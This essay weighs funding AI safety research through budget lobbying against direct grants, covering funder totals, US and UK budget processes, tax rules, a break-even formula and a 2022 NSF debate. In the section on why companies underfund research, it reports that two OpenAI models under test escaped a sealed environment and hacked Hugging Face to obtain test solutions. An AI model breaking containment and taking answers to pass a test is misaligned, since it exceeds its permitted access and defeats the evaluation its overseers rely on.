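# Lobbying for Public AI Safety Research Budgets as an Alternative to Direct Grants

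## How donors and governments pay for AI safety research

A donor with $2 million to spend on increasing research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can give it to researchers as a *direct grant*, which covers a small team's salaries and computing bills for a year or two. The donor can instead fund *budget advocacy*, which tries to persuade a government to spend more on the same research. This money pays lobbyists, analysts who write reports, organisers who collect signatures for coalition letters, and former officials who brief legislative staff. Advocacy appeals to donors because public research budgets run to billions, and a small increase in one of them could exceed anything the donor could afford. However, a campaign can fail and produce no research.

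### What counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, either because a system pursues goals its developers did not intend or because people misuse it. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does), control (monitoring and restricting a system so that it can do little damage even if it behaves badly) and evaluation (testing what a system can and will do).

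Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since a better method for making a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to separate them for rules that would cap the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They conceded that no classification could reliably identify which activities end up doing so, and chose to count doubtful work as capabilities. A company adding up its own safety budget has an incentive to count such work as safety, so any company-reported figures below may be too high.

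### Who pays now

The best figures available are for philanthropic funding. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. These totals cover security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, bringing people and organisations into the field) as well as technical safety, so the share that goes to research is unknown. Single grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving also says staff time is its main constraint, which suggests that a further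 $2 million for grants would be easier to find now than a few years ago.

For the other funders there is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for people who seek or give money in the field. Its larger entries are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
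| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |

With the smaller funders included, the entries add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both sums are uncertain. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is about $50 million above the funder's own. Longview's figure for 2026 was calculated by doubling six months of growth in a total on its website. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, starts from $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Some money is also counted twice because one funder gives through another. Neither sum includes the largest pledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for a range of causes, including technical work on "resilience"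 to AI.

Companies may well spend more than donors do, but they publish only partial figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, or compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Converting that share into dollars takes some guesswork. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes the chips that serve customers. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab as splitting its compute among capability research,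 safety research and customers, and Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of the research compute alone. Six percent of the full $10 billion would be $600 million, so if that July week was typical, safety compute cost Anthropic less than that in the quarter, perhaps much less. Salaries are an additional cost.

The total also depends on what one counts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute. Counting that as safety spending produces an enormous total, though monitoring a model in use is closer to a running cost than to research. Headcounts suggest a much smaller effort. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.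 A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* pointed out that counting published papers will overstate safety's share of research, because frontier labs rarely publish the work that improves their models.

Government spending is the hardest to add up, because safety research seldom has its own budget line. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has had a budget in the tens of millions of pounds a year, and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a smaller one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists UK AISI seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for projects that protect society's systems against AI. Governments also fund safety research through university grants, but these are grouped with other computer science funding. Governments are probably by far the smallest of the three payers, but they have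 the largest research budgets, and budget advocates hope to direct more of that money to safety.

### How the United States decides

The most important agencies here are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research outside medicine, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Agencies start drafting their budget plans about eighteen months before the US fiscal year begins on 1 October. They send the drafts to the White House budget office in the autumn, and the president sends Congress a request early in the new year. An outside group can try to get a programme into the draft by persuading agency officials and budget staff.

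Congress does not have to follow the president's budget request. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* compares recent requests with what Congress enacted. For fiscal 2026, the president requested $3.9 billion for the NSF and Congress enacted $8.75 billion. He requested about $833 million for NIST and Congress enacted about $1.85 billion. The 2027 request repeats the cuts, with about $4 billion for the NSF and $800 million for NIST. Congress is therefore a better place than the administration to seek new money at present, though anyone asking for it must compete for attention with universities and scientific societies trying to protect their existing funding.

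Congress uses two kinds of law to fund research. An *authorization* permits a programme and caps its funding, and an *appropriation* provides the money. Appropriations can fall far short of the authorized amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more than $15 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. A campaign that wins only an authorization must still seek an appropriation, though it can cite the statute in its next request. Authorizing committees are often more willing to help because an authorization doesn't commit any money that year.

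The House and Senate each have an appropriations committee with twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one spending bill. The subcommittee on Commerce, Justice and Science handles funding for both the NSF and NIST. In the spring, members of Congress send the subcommittees requests for the programmes they favour, and this is the stage most open to outside groups. An advocacy group can draft a request, find a member to submit it and recruit others to sign. It can then lobby the subcommittee's staff, who decide which of several thousand requests to keep.

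The appropriations bill usually gives an agency one large sum for a broad account. More detailed instructions go into *report language*, the part of the accompanying documents that explains how Congress wants the money used, for instance that the agency should spend at least $10 million of an account on testing AI models. Most report language lacks the force of law, but agencies tend to follow it because the same subcommittee will write next year's bill. For something as small as AI safety research, a sentence in a report can be all that lobbyists need, and it is easier to get than a new line in the statute. However, it can achieve little if it directs the agency to do more with the same total.

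After the two chambers agree on a text and the president signs it, the agency sends Congress a spending plan that divides each account among programmes. Officials have discretion over this plan and over the call for proposals they later write for researchers. An outside group with technical credibility can influence both, even after lobbyists have started work on the next year's bill.

Congress rarely finishes its twelve annual spending bills on time. When it misses the deadline, it can pass a *continuing resolution*, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels for some weeks or months and normally bars them from starting anything new. The House cleared one for fiscal 2027 on 1 September 2026, to last until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its bills on 16 November, more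 than six weeks into the fiscal year they were meant to fund. By the end of November, Congress had still not completed the twelve bills. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee, expected another continuing resolution to last into February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

A campaign that wins in committee may therefore wait half a year for the money. The exceptions are "anomalies", extra sums that negotiators attach to a continuing resolution. The White House had already sent Congress a list of requests that included missile defence and wildfire suppression, and a research programme of a few million dollars would need a powerful sponsor to get onto such a list. A donor who starts a campaign in December 2026 is in practice aiming at fiscal 2028, for which the agencies have already drafted their plans. Researchers might receive the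 first grants during 2028.

### How Britain decides

Britain decides most public research funding through a spending review every few years, in which the Treasury, the finance ministry, fixes what each department may spend for several years ahead. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which cover most research, up to 2029–30. Departments submit bids, which ministers and officials negotiate in private. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides its budget among the bodies it supports, including UK AISI and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of university research. Parliament votes on the totals each year, but the House of Commons cannot raise them and rarely cuts them.

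A British campaign therefore has few people to persuade, most of them ministers, their advisers and civil servants in two departments. Its best chances come in the months before a review, when the science department is writing its bid, and just after, when the department shares out what it got. Between reviews, new money has to come from a Budget announcement, the Treasury's reserve or another programme in the same department. A British campaign that loses may have to wait for the next review, while a US campaign can try again the next year. Money won in a British review should last longer, though.

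### Who may pay for lobbying

US tax law restricts which donors can fund lobbying, and through which organisations. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts, but lobbying may not make up a substantial part of the charity's work. Most charities can choose a clearer test that limits lobbying to a share of their spending. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 and smaller percentages above that, up to $1 million a year, however large the charity is.

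Lobbying here means only attempts to influence specific legislation, including appropriation bills. It does not include balanced research reports that set out the facts fully, or efforts to persuade an agency to spend its existing money in a certain way. An ordinary charity can therefore do much budget advocacy, especially around spending plans.

A 501(c)(4) organisation, the tax code's category for groups that promote social welfare, may lobby for its cause without limit. Its donors get no deduction, which matters to a rich donor. Suppose the donor with $2 million has an income of $10 million. From 2026 the deduction saves at most 35 cents on the dollar, and gifts up to the first 0.5 percent of income, here $50,000, are not deductible. A $2 million cash gift to a charity then saves about $680,000 in federal tax and costs the donor about $1.32 million. For the same personal cost, the donor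 could give a 501(c)(4) about $1.32 million, so each dollar given there has to do about one and a half times as much good to match the gift to the charity.

Private foundations, the usual vehicle for large family fortunes, face the tightest rules on lobbying. The law taxes any money that a foundation spends on lobbying or earmarks for it. A foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It may also give to a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work and with extra monitoring. Individuals who give from their own taxed income face the fewest restrictions, so a foundation that favors advocacy may have to leave the lobbying to them.

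### Leverage, counterfactuals and crowding out

Advocates usually describe their results as *leverage*, the additional public research money that results from each dollar spent on advocacy. Leverage is hard to estimate mostly because it depends on the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose the $2 million campaign ends with Congress giving the NSF $50 million for AI safety research. If Congress would have given $30 million anyway, the campaign is responsible for only $20 million.

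Some of that money may replace existing funding rather than add to it. *Crowding out* is a fall in one source of funding caused by a rise in another. If the NSF makes room for the new programme by cutting $8 million from grants that already supported safety research, and a philanthropist withdraws $2 million because the government is now funding the field, the field has gained $10 million. Leverage is then five to one, rather than the twenty-five to one that might appear in a press release.

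## The case for advocacy: a small gift that moves a large budget

Advocacy that brought in five public dollars for every dollar given would be worth considering even if the government spent the money far less well than the donor could. Advocates hope for a higher return because they believe that AI companies leave important safety research undone, that governments could easily afford it, and that hardly anyone is asking governments to pay for it.

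The hope of winning public funding for AI safety research is about as old as the field. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which its author financed from a pension, names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the most important source of money for research on the general problem. The institute relied mainly on donations. The book presents turning public awareness of the danger into public funding as the obvious next step.

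### Why companies underfund the research

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and its producer cannot keep others from using it. A published method for detecting when a language model is deceiving its users is close to a public good. The company that develops it pays the full cost, but rivals can copy the method, and most of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from any of these companies. A company that considers only its own returns will therefore do less of this research than the public would want.

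*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this argument to AI *assurance*, the work of finding and managing the risks of AI systems. Assurance draws on interpretability, alignment and research into resisting attacks. The paper responds to an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test broke out of a sealed environment and hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Nobody had programmed the models to do this, so OpenAI had no faulty line of code to correct. The group argues that competition pushes companies to spend on stronger models, and that assurance research is too difficult for even a willing company to make enough progress alone.

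In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (a science-policy think tank), Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that lose customers or create liability, such as a chatbot that gives bad service or a car that crashes. The likely gaps are in costly basic research on how capabilities emerge, protection of AI infrastructure against hostile states, and failures that arise when many AI agents interact and no one is clearly liable. This narrower argument is more convincing than the general one, since the market does reward a model that follows instructions. It also helps a donor decide what to lobby for, because a public programme that paid for ordinary product reliability would mostly save companies money.

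How much safety research is enough is a matter of judgement. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is far lower, though compute is only part of a budget. A campaign could use the one-third figure as a target backed by famous researchers, but the figure doesn't show what the last dollar would achieve. Gan also cites the economist Charles Jones, who in 2025 asked how much society should spend to reduce AI risk and whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. If Congress passed a dedicated tax, it could free a programme from some of the yearly competition for appropriations.

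### What a government could add

One percent of the NSF's fiscal 2026 appropriation would be $87.5 million, more than the roughly $70 million Redwood Research is getting from Coefficient Giving over two years. Public funding can also last, because continuing resolutions keep existing programmes funded while blocking new ones. A campaign that gets a programme into the budget once may therefore secure several years of funding.

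Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further, claiming that only the federal government can fund assurance research at "the scale, consistency, and diversity that it requires". Scale is now the weakest part of this claim. In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told a House committee that a $1 million OpenAI grant programme for defensive cybersecurity was orders of magnitude too small to shape research, and wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to map the inner workings of AI models. Three years later, donors expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in a single year, and few of the federal programmes that advocates request are nearly that large.

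The points about consistency and diversity are stronger. Most philanthropic money for the field comes from a handful of funders, and one of the largest owns a stake in OpenAI. A public programme could keep researchers employed if one of these funders changed its strategy, and it could back approaches that private funders had rejected.

Advocates also count on a lack of competition. Universities and scientific societies lobby to protect the NSF's total budget, but they have no obvious reason to care whether $20 million of it goes to interpretability. A small group that brings a draft paragraph of report language may be the only one asking for that allocation. The proposals also take little staff time to produce, as Kraprayoon wrote the assurance memo during a six-month, part-time fellowship.

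Other groups already lobby for this funding, however. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, records that more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress in April 2024 to fund NIST's AI work in full. A new donor would find allies, but an extra lobbyist probably achieves less than the first one did.

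### What the advocates are asking for

Kraprayoon's main request with a cost estimate is an NSF fellowship at about $40 million a year, including a budget for grants. It would support doctoral students and postdocs in AI security and reliability, and recruit other researchers for fixed terms to hand out small, fast grants. Kraprayoon also wants a research consortium of government, companies and universities, led jointly by the NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

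A companion memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, starts earlier in the budget process by recommending that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the national plan for AI research. The White House budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan in their budget requests, and grants, prizes and tax credits would come once Congress had appropriated the money. Few people need to agree at the start, but later officials would have several chances to drop the idea.

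The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Watney co-founded, has asked for larger sums. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI could spend some of it on contracts with AI companies, such as subsidising computing for their alignment teams. The paper also recommends that DARPA and the NSF fund research on verification technology, which checks what other people's AI systems and chips are doing. Only part of this would be alignment research, so a donor should not count the full $84 million as a gain for alignment.

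Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for assurance programmes and "moonshots", and recommends the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks, would have the Department of Homeland Security run prize competitions in interpretability and robustness. It authorizes only $10 million in total for fiscal 2026 to 2030, an average of $2 million a year, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. As of May 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), listed no action since the bill's introduction.

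The government has started something close to what these groups wanted. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a joint programme with the NSF, in collaboration with CAISI, for research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. In June 2026, DARPA (2026) asked universities for ideas for projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million. At those prices, an extra $20 million a year would pay for about 7 to 26 projects. By late August the programme's forum had 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Expanding AI Forge should be easier than creating a rival. But the programme might grow anyway, which makes it harder to say what a new campaign would add.

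### When a campaign beats a grant

A donor can compare any of these campaigns with direct grants by using a short formula:

**value per dollar = (Δp × B × T × q) ÷ C**

Here Δp is how much the campaign raises the probability of success, B is the extra public budget per year if it succeeds, T is the number of years the money lasts, and C is the campaign's cost. The quality discount, q, is the safety value of one public dollar divided by that of one dollar the donor grants directly. If q is 0.3, $1 million in public spending is worth as much for safety as $300,000 in direct grants.

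A result above 1 means that the campaign beats direct grants of the same cost. Without q, the formula gives the campaign's expected leverage, which must exceed 1 ÷ q for the campaign to beat grants. If the discount q is 0.3, the campaign must yield more than $3.33 of public money, in expectation, per dollar spent.

Setting the value to 1 and solving for Δp gives the *break-even probability*, C ÷ (B × T × q). Take an invented example, a $2 million campaign for $20 million a year with a discount of 0.3. If the money lasts one year, a win is worth $6 million in direct grants, and the campaign must raise the chance of winning by 33 percentage points to break even. If the money lasts five years, a win is worth $30 million and 6.7 points are enough. The break-even probability for the same campaign under other assumptions is:

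| Quality discount | Money lasts 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 11% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 2% | 1% |

Δp is the change in the chance of funding, which may be much smaller than the chance itself. If Congress had a 60 percent chance of funding the programme anyway and the campaign raises that to 65 percent, the campaign will probably look successful, but its Δp is only 5 percentage points. Over five years, that increase is worth $1.5 million in direct grants, which is less than the campaign cost.

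By this formula, a $2 million campaign for Kraprayoon's $40 million fellowship would break even if it raised the chance of funding by 3.3 percentage points, again assuming five years of money and a discount of 0.3. The same campaign for the Reliable AI Research Act would have to raise the chance of passage by 67 points, even if Congress appropriated every dollar authorized. Spending $2 million on that bill makes sense only if its passage would lead to something larger.

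Tax adds to the cost for some donors. For the rich donor described earlier, a $2 million gift to a 501(c)(4) organisation costs as much as a charitable gift of about $3 million, which raises the break-even probability in the five-year case from 6.7 to about 10 points.

The formula treats winning as all or nothing. In practice, a campaign that asks for $20 million may get $5 million, or a sentence of report language that an agency only partly follows. The donor can account for this by estimating the average budget with and without the campaign and using the difference in place of Δp × B. Finding a basis for any of these estimates is harder.

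### The clean-energy forecast

Around 2019, the crowdfunding site Let's Fund made the closest published estimate, for a campaign to increase clean energy research. The campaign raised money for a programme at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Let's Fund's *Clean Energy Innovation Policy* page says donations would pay for more staff, reports, workshops and briefings arguing for larger and better-spent research budgets. The reasoning was the same as for AI safety. The page quotes Bill Gates, who says companies neglect basic research because society gains far more from it than the inventor can capture.

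The site's spreadsheet, *Cost-effectiveness of Clean Energy R&D policy research*, contains three cases:

| | Pessimistic | Realistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual research budget to increase | $7.1bn | $11.05bn | $15bn |
| Size of the increase | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that ITIF's work leads to it | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected gain per year | $710,000 | $55.25m | $750m |
| Cost over three years | $2m | $1.5m | $0.5m |
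| Public dollars per dollar | 0.4 | 37 | 1,500 |

The pessimistic budget covers the United States alone, and the optimistic one covers all the countries in Mission Innovation, an agreement to double clean-energy research spending by 2021. The realistic figure is the midpoint of the two rather than an actual budget. The 50 percent increase comes from a projection that the countries would meet only half their pledge, leaving $7.5 billion a year for a campaign to win. The spreadsheet gives no basis for the 10 percent in the realistic case. It labels the chances of 1, 5 and 10 percent "subjective input", with a note that clean-energy research is tractable and popular.

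The calculation divides one year's gain by three years' cost, which makes the campaign look worse than the inputs imply. Dividing the realistic gain by one year's cost gives 110 public dollars per dollar instead of 37. If the increase lasted five years, the full three-year cost would yield 184 public dollars per dollar. The change matters most in the pessimistic case, where counting three years of gains against three years of costs raises the ratio from 0.36 to 1.07, so the campaign would move about as much public money as it cost.

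Correcting that mismatch does little to narrow the range. The range from 0.355 (the unrounded pessimistic figure) to 1,500 spans a factor of about 4,200, which is the product of four ranges: a factor of 2 for the budget, 50 for the size of the increase, 10 for the chance and 4 for the cost. The forecast is therefore most sensitive to the size of the increase and the chance, the two inputs with the least evidence behind them.

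The range is also wider than it needs to be, because each extreme case assumes that every input goes badly or well at once. If each input's range covered 90 percent of its plausible values, and the inputs varied independently and followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent range for the result would span a factor of about 120. But the inputs probably aren't independent, since a hostile Congress would reduce both the chance of an increase and its size. The extreme cases also combine the inputs oddly. In the optimistic case, one extra employee has a 10 percent chance of bringing about a $7.5 billion increase, while in the pessimistic case, four extra employees have a 1 percent chance of adding $71 million.

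A donor who wants the average return has to weigh all three cases rather than use the realistic figure alone. Giving the pessimistic and realistic cases 45 percent weight each and the optimistic case 10 percent produces an average of 167 public dollars per dollar, of which 150 come from the optimistic case. Lowering that case's weight to 1 percent would remove most of the average. The average return therefore depends mainly on how likely the optimistic case is, and nobody has good evidence about that. In all three cases the campaign most likely moves nothing, and even in the optimistic case it fails nine times out of ten.

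The forecast does show that the campaign cost little compared with the budgets at stake. In the realistic case, it needed only a 0.14 percent chance of success to break even, so the guess of 5 percent could be 37 times too high and the donor could still expect a dollar of public research for each dollar given. Multiplying by the quality discount of 0.3 reduces that margin to 11 times.

That margin doesn't apply to AI safety campaigns. The clean-energy figures depend on an existing research budget of billions, 10 percent of which is a huge sum. The hypothetical AI campaign, with the same 5 percent chance of winning $20 million a year for five years, returns only $0.75 of grant value per dollar spent. To return 37 public dollars per dollar spent, counting only one year of funding, it would need to win about $1.5 billion a year, a sixth of the NSF's appropriation. The case for AI safety advocacy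 is strongest if a small first programme would grow into a large one, and a forecast should state how likely that is instead of assuming it.

### Shared credit, opposition and moved money

Donors can't easily judge advocacy by its past successes, because these are hard to attribute. Founders Pledge's *How Philanthropists Can Impact $60B+ of Innovation Funding* holds that philanthropic research "directly led" to the US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which began with a five-year budget of $21 billion. It credits work that included a 2019 report from the EFI Foundation, an energy think tank, but acknowledges that the report built on several earlier proposals by other nonprofits. Founders Pledge gave the think tank $550,000 in 2025, years after the office opened, so dividing $21 billion by that grant would not measure its return. The Institute for Progress similarly credits a proposal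 by Watney with inspiring a billion-dollar NSF programme. Both organisations may be right that this work helped. But Founders Pledge is seeking donations and the Institute for Progress is recruiting authors for further proposals, so neither has much reason to dwell on who else was involved.

AI Forge could produce the same kind of competing claims. In June 2025 Kraprayoon proposed a DARPA–NSF consortium and urged the White House to include assurance research in its AI Action Plan. The plan, published in July, called for a DARPA-led programme in collaboration with CAISI and the NSF, and DARPA (2026) quotes that line as the origin of AI Forge. Kraprayoon's memo may have influenced the plan, or officials may have had the idea already. In 2023 Watney had also asked Congress for a large interpretability effort.

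Suppose five groups spend $2 million each on a campaign that wins $50 million in public funding. If each takes full credit, each can report winning 25 public dollars per dollar spent, though together they won only five. Splitting the credit equally would correct the total, but it wouldn't tell a donor what one more gift would change. If the campaign needed all five groups, each group's $2 million made the whole difference, but if any four would have been enough, the fifth added nothing. Groups rarely address this when they describe their own successes.

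The announced size of a win can also be misleading. Founders Pledge reports that the 2021 infrastructure law allocated $61 billion to the Energy Department, but only about 5 percent had reached projects on the ground by mid-2025. In May 2025 the department cancelled nearly $4 billion in projects. B in the formula should be the money that researchers eventually receive, which may be much less than the amount announced.

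Opposition lowers Δp. Few people have a reason to campaign against interpretability research as such, so most opponents will be people who want the same money, along with an administration that has asked to cut the NSF by more than half. Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of success from 20 to 35 percent if unopposed, but only to 25 percent if rivals respond. That 5-point rise is less than the 6.7 points needed in the five-year example. Kraprayoon's consortium tries to win over companies, which might otherwise oppose it, by offering them early access to results and full commercial rights. This might bring industry lobbyists onto the same side, but it risks using public money for research that the companies would have paid for themselves.

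The new money may also crowd out other research. Kraprayoon said that agencies could start the plan on a smaller scale within existing budgets by moving 5 to 10 percent of their AI research funds to security and assurance. The fellowship could begin as a pilot drawing on the NSF's existing programme for graduate students. Moving existing funds is politically easier than asking for new money, but it lowers the value of a win. If the displaced research was worth 0.1 on the same scale, a discount of 0.3 falls to 0.2, and the break-even probability over five years rises from 6.7 to 10 points. For a safety donor, the loss would be larger if the money came from robustness research, and might be zero if it came from research that mainly makes AI more capable.

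The donor may never find out which of these happened. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy think tank, tried to trace five years of federal spending on AI research and found no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress had authorised and appropriated (SCSP, 2024). Continuing resolutions made individual programmes especially hard to follow. An agency can satisfy a campaign by renaming old grants, and an outsider would struggle to tell.

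## The case for direct grants: control, speed and research quality

A donor who pays researchers directly knows who received the money and how they plan to use it, and can decline to pay them again. In January 2022 several people in the field argued about how much that control is worth after some of them tried to get AI safety onto the NSF's list of topics to fund.

### A plan to win over the NSF

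The NSF asked the public which topics its Convergence Accelerator programme should fund in 2023. Evan R. Murphy posted a plan on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the field's researchers and donors talk to each other, for several people to send the NSF separate but related proposals by 28 February. In *Action* (2022), Murphy asked readers to fill in a short form and then take a few small steps over about five weeks to help make the case for AI safety.

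The organisers hoped to add millions of dollars to the grants available in 2023. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who first suggested the plan, had seen a similar effort work. After a group coordinated its answers to an earlier request, the NSF picked disinformation as one of two topics for 2021. About $9 million in grants followed, some of it for Dori-Hacohen's own research. Dori-Hacohen argued that even a failed attempt might make the officials who run NSF competitions more interested in AI safety.

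Few budget campaigns are this cheap. It needed no lobbyists and no vote in Congress, because the NSF already had the money and was only choosing a topic. In the formula for comparing campaigns with grants, C was almost zero, so nearly any increase in the chance of success would have justified the campaign, provided that the quality discount q was above zero. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought q was probably below zero. If public money does damage the field, a campaign that wins more of it per dollar spent does more harm.

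### Habryka's objections

Habryka's first reason was that the field already had plenty of money, so even a large NSF contribution would barely increase the total. Another commenter noted that the NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, but the programme in question had only $12.5 million. The commenter doubted that anyone could get the NSF to spend 2 percent of its budget, $170 million, on AI safety in 2023, and was fairly confident that private funders would pay for $170 million of good proposals if they existed.

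This objection rests on checkable figures, and its strength has changed with the field's finances. Defenders of the plan replied that the glut could end quickly, which Habryka thought very unlikely. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the field lost one of its largest sources of money. Giving has since grown fast, and money is plentiful again. However, a glut also weakens the case for direct grants. If good researchers are scarcer than money, the donor's own $2 million will achieve little too, so q, which compares public dollars with donated ones, need not change.

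Habryka had also talked over the years to people at several organisations who had accepted government funding, and thought they had regretted it in every case because it distorted their research. This evidence is anecdotal, as Habryka named nobody and gave no count, and people unhappy with government money may be more likely to discuss it with a sceptic. Dori-Hacohen, a counterexample from the same discussion, had received NSF money and wanted others to have it. A donor considering a large campaign could test the claim cheaply by interviewing a couple of dozen safety researchers who have held public grants.

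Habryka also claimed that funders like the NSF had derailed whole fields, a historical claim that evidence could settle. Habryka gave one example, nanotechnology, and had the impression that the same had happened to several other fields.

Habryka's 2022 prediction that NSF involvement would attract "adversarial actors" was a guess, and he did not say who they would be. It has held up better than the other objections because of what happened to the disinformation grants that Dori-Hacohen had presented as a model. In 2023, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, reported on several of the NSF's misinformation grants. According to the outlet, which cites the House Judiciary Committee, the official running the Accelerator's disinformation track then suggested taking videos about the work off YouTube.

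In April 2025 the NSF announced new priorities and began cancelling grants that did not fit them. NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025) rules out support for research that aims to combat misinformation and says researchers who lost such awards cannot appeal. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) counted about 430 cancelled grants worth $328 million. One was to produce a tool for detecting AI-generated videos and photos, according to Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (2025). A court order in June 2025 reinstated some of the terminated awards.

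Research on detecting AI fakes is close to AI safety research, but a safety programme is probably in less danger at present. Misinformation research drew political attacks because it touched on what Americans may say, which interpretability research does not, and the same NSF guidance also lists AI among the administration's priorities. Still, a campaign that counts on five years of funding has to allow for at least one presidential election.

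Habryka was least sure of the last objection, that prestigious research on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) might encourage a race to build it, presumably by convincing governments of its power. Habryka even thought it plausible that *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about those dangers, had been bad for the world. This worry is less convincing now than it was in 2022. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* lists AI first among the technologies the agency wants to advance, so another safety programme would do little to draw the government's attention to the subject.

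### Relabelled research

Another commenter doubted that the NSF would fund the right research, because its reviewers might have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem. The commenter also argued that most good safety researchers could get private money faster and would have little reason to apply, since applications took a long time to write and decisions took more than six months. The grants would then go mainly to academics in neighbouring fields who could describe their existing work as safety.

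An NSF official said that the agency struggles to recruit reviewers for small research communities and fast-developing technologies, according to FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. AI safety fits both descriptions, so this is some evidence that the NSF would struggle to find reviewers for it.

The claim about applicants is more speculative. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered grants in 2025, invited people who had "barely thought about" its topics to apply, because many researchers had recently switched into safety and done valuable work. A funder needs to know the subject well to distinguish academics from neighbouring fields who will change what they work on from those who will only retitle their proposals.

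Relabelling can make q much lower without making public money harmful. If 70 percent of a programme's grant money goes to relabelled work with no value for safety, and the rest is spent as well as the donor's own, q is 0.3. If 90 percent is wasted, q falls to 0.1 and the break-even probability triples, but a campaign as cheap as Murphy's could still be worth running.

q would fall below zero only if the relabelled work made other research worse. Some alignment researchers expect this. They argue that alignment has no reliable test of whether work has helped, so weak work survives. Once weak work makes up most of the field, the people who do it train newcomers, review proposals and advise officials. Others point out that machine learning, a huge field, still makes progress despite its many weak papers, because experiments show which methods work.

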